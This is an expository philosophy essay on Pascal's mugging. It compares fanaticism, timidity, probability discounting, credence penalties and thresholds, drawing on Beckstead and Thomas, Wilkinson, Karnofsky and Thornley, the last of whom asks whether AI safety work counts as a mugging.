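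If you have circular preferences, you might hope to protect yourself by looking ahead. Gustafsson describes a corrupt dean who offers three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer the full professorship to the associate one, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. You start with the full professorship, pay $20 for each of three swaps, and end up where you began, $60 poorer. If you had looked ahead, you would have stopped after the first swap.

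But the dean could arrange his offers differently. He first offers to confirm your full professorship at once for $20. If you decline, he will offer you the associate post, and if you decline that too, the assistant post. You know that you would take the assistant post at the last step, so at the middle step you would take the associate post instead. At the start, you are therefore choosing between the associate post and the full professorship for $20. Looking ahead leads you to pay the $20, although you would have kept the full professorship for nothing by declining all three offers.

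Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, which they call *tail discounting*. Someone following it sorts a gamble's outcomes from worst to best. They ignore any outcome so bad that the chance of doing that badly or worse is below the threshold, and any outcome so good that the chance of doing that well or better is below it. They then compare gambles by the expected value of what remains, and use the ignored outcomes only to break ties.

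With a threshold just above 1 in 20, the friend would still accept the first bet on the die. But the second would raise his chance of losing $1,000 to 1 in 10, so he would refuse it. The raffle of rice doesn't help the mugger either, because the prize he offers is still at the top of the list and its probability is still negligible.

Tail discounting gives Gilberte a consistent ranking, but the dealer with the coin can still get her to give up a tenth of a day. The threshold also has odd effects on gambles close to it. If a chance of creating 10^80 lives is just below the threshold, she ranks it no higher than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life. And with a threshold of 0.00001, she will give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize.

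Unlike Jacqueline, who demands better evidence for larger sacrifices, Gilberte demands the same evidence for any sacrifice, and a mugger can exploit this. Once her credence in him is safely above 1 in 100,000, he can ask for her wallet or for the rest of her life.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of ranking gambles has an unattractive consequence, whether or not it uses expected utility. In their example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by 10 and your chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and you die that night.

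Yudkowsky's *Lifespan Dilemma* has a similar chain. Beckstead and Thomas use theirs to prove that anyone who ranks gambles must accept at least one of these:

- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness: for any sure good and any tiny probability, some finite prize makes the long shot better.
- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability.
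- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If you aren't timid, the devil can always make up for a slight loss of probability with a large enough prize. He can therefore take you from a ticket that is certain to win to one with any chance above zero, however small, in a finite number of steps, each of which you consider an improvement. If your ranking is transitive, you must consider the last ticket better than the first. The first ticket could have promised any sure good, so you are a fanatic.

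Pascal makes all 50,000 exchanges. Jacqueline makes five, which leaves her with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. She won't give up another tenth of a percentage point for a million years, because she values 100,000 years almost as much as any longer life. Gilberte makes 11,507 exchanges and stops just before her chance would drop below 1 in 100,000. She refuses the mugger as firmly as Jacqueline does, but, like Pascal, she will almost certainly die that night.

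Someone who gives up transitivity can accept every exchange and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But his preferences then form a circle, and the devil can charge him for going round it, as the dean did. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think a reader could reasonably become more confident in that option after reading their paper, since they find new problems only for the other two.

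### The price of timidity

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to argue against one defence of timidity, that when the prize is already large, even a small chance of losing it matters. Suppose a timid person prefers a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. An improved raffle has the same chance of winning, but a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100 and 999 lives the other time. The next version raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998.

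Each change makes the likely result 10 times better and at worst loses one life. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the timid person was wrong to prefer the original raffle. To keep her preference, she has to object to one of the changes, and it is hard to say which.

A ceiling can also make a person take tiny probabilities seriously. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians have good records of an equally happy past but can't rule out that an earlier generation forged them. Its people can choose a modest benefit for everyone alive, received only if the records are true, or a similar benefit for a few people, received only if the records are false. A ceiling may favour the few, because if the records are true, the world is already so good that further benefits add almost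 nothing.

Jacqueline could ignore the ancient Egyptians because a known past reduces the value of all her options by the same proportion. This answer to the Egyptology objection fails when she is unsure about the past, because her options then lose value only if past people were happy. Suppose she counts everyone's days, and records describe 10,000 people who had 10,000 happy days each. If the records are true, every benefit she can provide shrinks to less than one part in 10^43 of its usual value. Even if she thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the records are false and nobody was happy, she will make nearly every decision as though that were true.

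Fanaticism causes problems even without muggers. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of enough happy years to any sure finite number of them. An infinite number would be better still, so he must also prefer the same tiny chance of living happily for ever. He therefore has no defence against Pascal's Wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants being nearly certain that infinite value is impossible and having to choose between building a Utopia and researching ways to create infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend almost all their resources on the research, and continue even as they grew surer that it would fail.

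A refuser who isn't certain of her values may not escape this. Suppose Jacqueline gives Pascal's scale a weight of 1 per cent and her own a weight of 99 per cent, and maximises the weighted total, which has no ceiling. At Bostrom's odds, a promise of 2,000 quadrillion days is worth 2 Utils to her through Pascal's share alone, so she hands over her wallet. She could avoid this by acting only on the scale she finds most plausible, as some philosophers recommend.

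### Ancient India and distant galaxies

Some philosophers argue that refusers should become fanatics. In one such argument, given by Beckstead and Thomas, we choose between a one-in-100-trillion chance of creating 1,000 good lives and a 10 per cent chance of creating a quadrillion. The 10 per cent chance is obviously better.

Now suppose that, whatever we do, 1,000 people will exist in a distant galaxy in exactly the cases where the 10 per cent chance would succeed. Counting both galaxies, the choice is between a slightly above 10 per cent chance of 1,000 lives and a 10 per cent chance of slightly more than a quadrillion lives. In some case of this kind, a timid person must say that the second option is no better, which means letting people she can't affect overturn an easy decision.

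Hayden Wilkinson's argument in *In Defense of Fanaticism* concerns ancient India, and an example with small numbers shows how it works. Suppose Arnauld would rather create one happy life for certain than have a 1-in-1,000 chance of creating 2,000. He doesn't know how good or bad life in ancient India was. Measured in happy lives, the total value of those lives could be any whole number, positive or negative. Zero is most likely, and each whole number further from zero is 0.05 per cent less likely than the one before.

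The sure life makes the difference to reaching a given total for ancient India and the present together only if India falls exactly one short. The long shot makes the difference if India falls short by anything from 1 to 2,000 and the gamble succeeds, which is at least 1.26 times as likely, whatever the total. So the long shot gives Arnauld a better chance of reaching *every* level of overall value, and it seems he should choose it.

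But if a historian told him how good life in ancient India had been, he would go back to preferring the sure life, whatever the answer was. He knows this in advance, so he has a reason to pay the historian to keep quiet, as Pascal paid the St Petersburg dealer. The same problem arises with a one-in-10-quadrillion chance if the uncertainty about India is large enough. Someone could avoid it by always taking such long shots, but that would make them a fanatic.

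Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind both arguments conflict with fanaticism itself. Wilkinson relies on the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option now if you know you wouldn't prefer it after learning more. Pascal violates this principle with his St Petersburg tickets, because he would swap whatever prize he learned he had won for a new ticket minus a day.

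The argument about the galaxies relies on judging what happens in each place separately, and that principle also causes problems. Let X be the number of lives in a St Petersburg prize, and toss another coin. If it lands heads, our galaxy gets 2X lives and a distant one gets 2, and if it lands tails, the two amounts are swapped. Each galaxy then has a ½ chance of 2 lives, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on, which are the same odds as X.

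If we can judge each galaxy separately, giving both X instead should make no difference. But that lowers the total from 2X + 2 to 2X, a loss of two lives whatever happens.

A defender of fanaticism can limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Kosonen reports that this version still implies fanaticism when combined with other plausible principles. But the example about India needs infinitely many possibilities. If life there had a worst possible value, the sure life would guarantee a total at least one unit higher than that, and the long shot wouldn't.

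Restricting the principle to finite gambles is reasonable, since infinite gambles cause trouble for almost everyone. But a refuser can fairly ask why she should trust the principle for finite gambles when it fails for infinite ones. The arguments show that refusing on principle has strange consequences, but not that a refuser contradicts herself.

### Four policies compared

Someone who refuses to pay because of low credences is vulnerable to a different kind of exploiter. The physicist who gave the dark energy equations a one-in-a-googolplex chance of being true would bet everything he owns against a penny that they are false. A colleague who had read the same data could accept the bet and arrange an experiment to test them. The physicist would almost certainly lose everything, but this would not be a Dutch book, because his credences are coherent.

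Jacqueline is less vulnerable to the pumps. If the dealer with the coin approached her and the coin landed heads, the long shot would be worth about 16.7 Utils to her and the certain day 1 Util. Before the toss, both values are half as large, so she still prefers the long shot and has no reason to pay to have it removed. Pascal is safe from the dealer for the same reason. Gustafsson argues that expected utility maximisers who look ahead can avoid exploitation even in an endless series of trades.

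The table assumes that the discounter and the person who lowers her credences both have unbounded utility.

| Policy | Sure loss | Almost certain loss | Loss of control | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded maximising | Not from finitely many finite gambles; possible with St Petersburg gambles | Yes, by paying every mugger | Yes, to anyone who promises enough | Fanaticism |
| Bounded maximising | Not from the standard pumps | Only if the ceiling or floor is far enough away for the mugger's odds | Limited, since larger demands need better evidence | Timidity, such as refusing a million years to keep a tenth of a percentage point |
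| Probability discounting | Yes, if she judges bets separately or can't keep to a plan | Yes, if she ignores a repeated risk each time | None below the threshold; above it, to anyone who promises enough | Timidity, with abrupt changes at the threshold |
| Credence penalties | Not from finitely many finite gambles | Not from bare promises; possible in bets against well-supported claims | Limited by the strength of the evidence | Rejecting good evidence when the stakes are vast |

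## Long shots with no mugger behind them

Most of the losses so far needed somebody to arrange them, whether a mugger, a dealer or the devil. We can test how much of the objection to paying depends on that person by removing them and keeping the tiny chance and the vast prize.

Suppose Pascal would have to give up one happy day to climb the hill behind his house. Berries grow at the top, and well-tested chemistry implies that eating one would give him a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Nobody owns the hill, and nobody else gains if he climbs it. The odds and stakes are the same as in Bostrom's mugging, so climbing has the same expected surplus of 99 Utils. If climbing seems right, exploitation was the only thing wrong with paying the mugger; otherwise, something else was wrong with it.

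A policy of climbing is easier to judge than a single climb, which takes only a day. If each berry has an independent chance of working, 10,000 climbs will take Pascal 27 years and give him about a 1-in-a-trillion chance of success. Few people would advise him to live like that, and learning that nobody was profiting from it would hardly change their minds. So an almost certain loss is troubling even without an exploiter.

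Part of the objection does disappear, though. If Pascal stays at home, the berries don't keep getting more potent until he changes his mind, and nobody can use them to make him join a cult or bomb a building.

The hill case also differs from the mugging in its evidence, since Pascal has chemistry to support the berries' powers but only a stranger's word for the Seventh Dimension. To remove that difference, suppose Pascal has no chemistry and simply wonders one morning whether the berries are magic, putting the chance at one in 10 quadrillion. The arithmetic is the same, but climbing the hill now seems even sillier. Some of our resistance to the mugger may therefore come from distrust of the probability.

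*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a question posted on LessWrong in October 2025, considers turning this distrust into a rule. Someone following it might act on a well-measured risk of 0.1 per cent but ignore a risk put at 5 per cent by abstract argument, because the true figure could be anything from 0.5 to 50 per cent. The post objects that this person would systematically neglect dangers that are hard to study but could still hurt them.

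### A prize that nobody can raise

Towards the end of their conversation, Russell's Arnauld asks Pascal to imagine benevolent people in the twenty-first century. They can buy nets that ward off deadly fevers, or they can fund an attempt to build "magical machines" that would help far more people if it worked. They estimate as honestly as they can how much good each project would do, and nobody is naming whatever prize it takes to win them over.

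This makes ordinary caution much more useful. Pascal's correction for his own errors, which in one case meant dividing his estimate by 225, gave him little protection from a mugger who could promise 1,000 times more. But the number of people the machines would help doesn't grow when donors become sceptical. If the project looks 100 times as good as the nets and the donors should divide that estimate by 225, the project is less than half as good as the nets, and they should buy the nets.

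The correction could also favour the machines, since Arnauld concedes that surprisingly low estimates may need raising. If the machines still look better after an honest correction, the donors should fund them, at least if they maximise expected value. Without a mugger, some long shot might win, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Shrinking rough estimates

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that we should trust rough estimates less than precise ones, even when the rough ones are unbiased. He compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most of us would expect the older one to be better. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate deals with this by adding 10 imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. That formula would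 give the new restaurant about 4.0 and the older one about 4.7.

Karnofsky applies the same idea to the mugger. Suppose life has taught you that the values of your possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is your prior. Someone now estimates that paying the mugger is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X as well. Bayes' rule tells you to average the two figures, weighting each by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

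(1 × 0 + 1/X² × X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

If X is 10, paying is worth 10/101, or about 0.1. If X is 1,000, it is worth about 0.001. So once a claim is larger than your prior's standard deviation, making it even larger reduces the value of paying. By contrast, someone who simply assigns a 99.99 per cent chance to the estimate being worthless values paying at 0.0001X, which is 100 when X is a million.

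The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes very large values almost impossible. If 1 on the scale is one life saved, the chance that any action saves 40 lives is less than 1 in 10^300. Yet a bus driver who brakes at the edge of a cliff may save 40 people. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on the post, denied that this kind of distribution is right for the mugger. Like the earlier proposals to make Pascal's credence fall as the promise grows, Karnofsky's prior needs a justification other than that it lets Pascal keep his wallet.

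Karnofsky says he trusts his intuitions about such cases more than his formula. Many of these cases involve no mugger. For example, you could ruin a $1,000 suit to save a child you can see drowning, or you could let the child drown, keep the suit, and give $1,000 to medical research on a wild guess that it will save two lives. If you took the guess at face value, you would choose the research.

Rough estimates can mislead people even when everyone is honest. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) connects Karnofsky's post with the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the option that looks best to be worse than it looks. Suppose your donation would save one life at any of 100 charities. If the estimates are unbiased but have errors with a standard deviation of one life, the highest estimate will be about 3.5 lives on average. If you pick the charity with that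 estimate, you will still save only one life.

People who take such estimates literally may also attract exploiters. Karnofsky worries that charities would have every incentive to say they were working on the highest-value programmes and then disclose nothing that might show they were achieving less.

None of this is an argument against maximising expected value. Ord distinguished that goal from how to calculate the value. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, took Karnofsky to be making a practical point. In his view, expected value may be the right goal even if explicit calculations usually mislead us. A defender of paying can accept all of this and say that Pascal should calculate more carefully.

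### The future as a mugger

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a new mugger approaches one of Pascal's descendants in a pub. This Pascal cares impartially about everyone's happiness and maximises expected utility. The mugger shows him research on *existential risk* (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and Pascal agrees that 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts.

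The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer is developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy another pint. Pascal's credence in the plague is one in a billion, and his credence in the story about the pint, if the plague is real, is one in a million. Buying the pint therefore has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion lives, or 10 lives in expectation.

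Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway. He puts the chance at 99 per cent, so the mugger divides the value by 100, which leaves a tenth of a life. Pascal buys him the pint. (The mugger says that this is worth 200 days, at 20,000 days to a life, but it comes to 2,000.)

This mugger is harder to dismiss than Bostrom's because the size of his prize comes from published estimates. He also sets it before Pascal names any odds, so he can't raise it if Pascal turns out to be more sceptical. But he still chooses his story to suit his purposes, and he gets a free drink from it.

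As Pascal turns to leave, the mugger warns him that he will be mugged for the rest of his life "by the future of humanity itself". Pascal can choose between two shops. Driving to one takes him past an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. But that shop has soothing blue packaging, while the other's is bright orange. If his custom keeps the blue shop in business, some future leader may shop there and be a little less likely to make a rash decision.

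Pascal hopes that these stories will balance out, as Hiller and Hasan's Pascal did in the alley. The mugger replies that they are unlikely to balance exactly. With the figures from the pub, if the choice of shop changes the chance of human survival by one in a quadrillion, that difference is worth a tenth of a life, far more than any saving on groceries. Pascal will have to think about extinction before every errand, and might have to commit murder if that had the higher expected value.

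Nobody profits from this or gives Pascal orders, yet his friends and his own plans count for as little as they would if he were obeying a mugger. The complaint that a payer loses control of his life is therefore partly a complaint about fanaticism. A mugger can also decide which possibility Pascal thinks about, and can choose one that serves the mugger's own ends.

Remote possibilities may also give Pascal a reason to refuse the original mugger. He could give his wallet to a village school instead, and one of its pupils might discover how to give people quadrillions of extra days. That is extremely unlikely, but it doesn't require a being from another dimension who needs a wallet, so it may be more likely than the mugger's story.

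But the school has other remote effects, some of them terrible. Suppose that the gift saves one life for certain, has a one-in-a-million chance of costing a billion lives, and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18. As Pascal considers each possibility in turn, the expected number of lives saved goes from

1 to −999 to 999,001.

If the stakes keep growing faster than the odds shrink, the total never settles, and the next possibility may always reverse Pascal's decision. De Blanc's theorem gives a reason to expect this of any agent with unbounded utility and a broad enough range of hypotheses. Pascal could get an answer by ignoring everything below some probability, but it would depend mostly on which possibilities lay just above the cut-off.

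In an example from *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, the problem arises from a birthday present. A friend gives you a lottery ticket with a 1-in-10-million chance of winning $50 million, so it is worth $5 on average. But you may be living in a simulation run by beings who disapprove of gambling and will punish you for accepting. To take the ticket, you would have to be extremely confident that no such beings exist, or find an equally likely story in which the simulators reward gamblers.

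### Where people put the line

If there is a probability below which we can ignore these stories, it seems to be lower than one in a million. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never face, and engineers inspect bridges that would very probably have stood anyway. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to wipe us out, which hit the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years. That is a risk of about one in a million per century, and most people are glad that somebody is watching. We might cut some of this spending if it cost too much for the risk it removed, but that would be an ordinary expected-value calculation.

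*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* reports a much lower figure, about one in a billion, from the philosopher Christian Tarsney. His argument relies on the same kind of uncertainty as the ancient India example. There, Arnauld's 1-in-1,000 long shot seemed clearly better because it raised his chance of reaching every level of overall value. With that much uncertainty, a long shot with less than a 1-in-2,000 chance could not do this, however large its prize. Our real uncertainty is much greater, so the threshold is much lower.

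Under Tarsney's argument, people may ignore chances below the threshold but don't have to, so it can't show that Pascal is wrong to pay. It also applies only to people who care about total value. Facts about ancient India are irrelevant to someone who cares instead about the difference she makes herself.

A commenter on the question proposed the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. If a bet pays k times the stake with probability p, the bettor should stake a fraction p − (1 − p)/k of their wealth. This fraction is never more than p, so under this rule Pascal should never stake more than a 10-quadrillionth of what he owns on a one-in-10-quadrillion chance, whatever the prize.

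Another commenter found that the rule leads to very different choices about losses. In his example, someone who claims to be a god demands 90 per cent of your wealth and threatens to take all but a googolplexth of it if you refuse. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do it. The rule measures wealth by its logarithm, so you lose 1 unit if you pay. If you refuse, you have a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10^100 units, which is an average loss of 10^88, so under the rule you should pay. The rule would also justify spending just as much on a wall against a flood with the same odds and the same effect.

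Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, asks which probability the line should apply to. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or hell on tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The 50 per cent chance of hell is no reason to pay him, because what matters is the chance that paying would make a difference, and that chance is tiny.

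Thornley thinks that work on AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging, because an individual's chance of averting catastrophe isn't so small. He rejects other people's argument that it can't be a mugging because an AI catastrophe is likely. He says that anyone is at most about four introductions away from the presidents and company heads who will make the important decisions. This is a reason to think that the chance is much better than the chance the mugger offers, though it doesn't show how large it is.

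One contributor's chance of making the difference may be the wrong test for a joint effort. In *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, Yudkowsky argues that when a large project either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome. He would compare the project to Pascal's Wager only if the project as a whole were unlikely to succeed. A commenter on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* argued that many small contributions can add up to a large change in the risk. If altruists all refused to help because their own share was tiny, they would all end up worse off by their own standards.

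Elections show why no fixed probability can separate sensible long shots from muggings. In a close race with N voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is very roughly 1 in N, but the result also affects about N people. If the electorate grows tenfold, the chance falls to about a tenth while the number of people affected rises tenfold, so the two changes roughly cancel. A fixed cutoff could still class voting as sensible in a small country and as a mugging in a large one, which would be odd.
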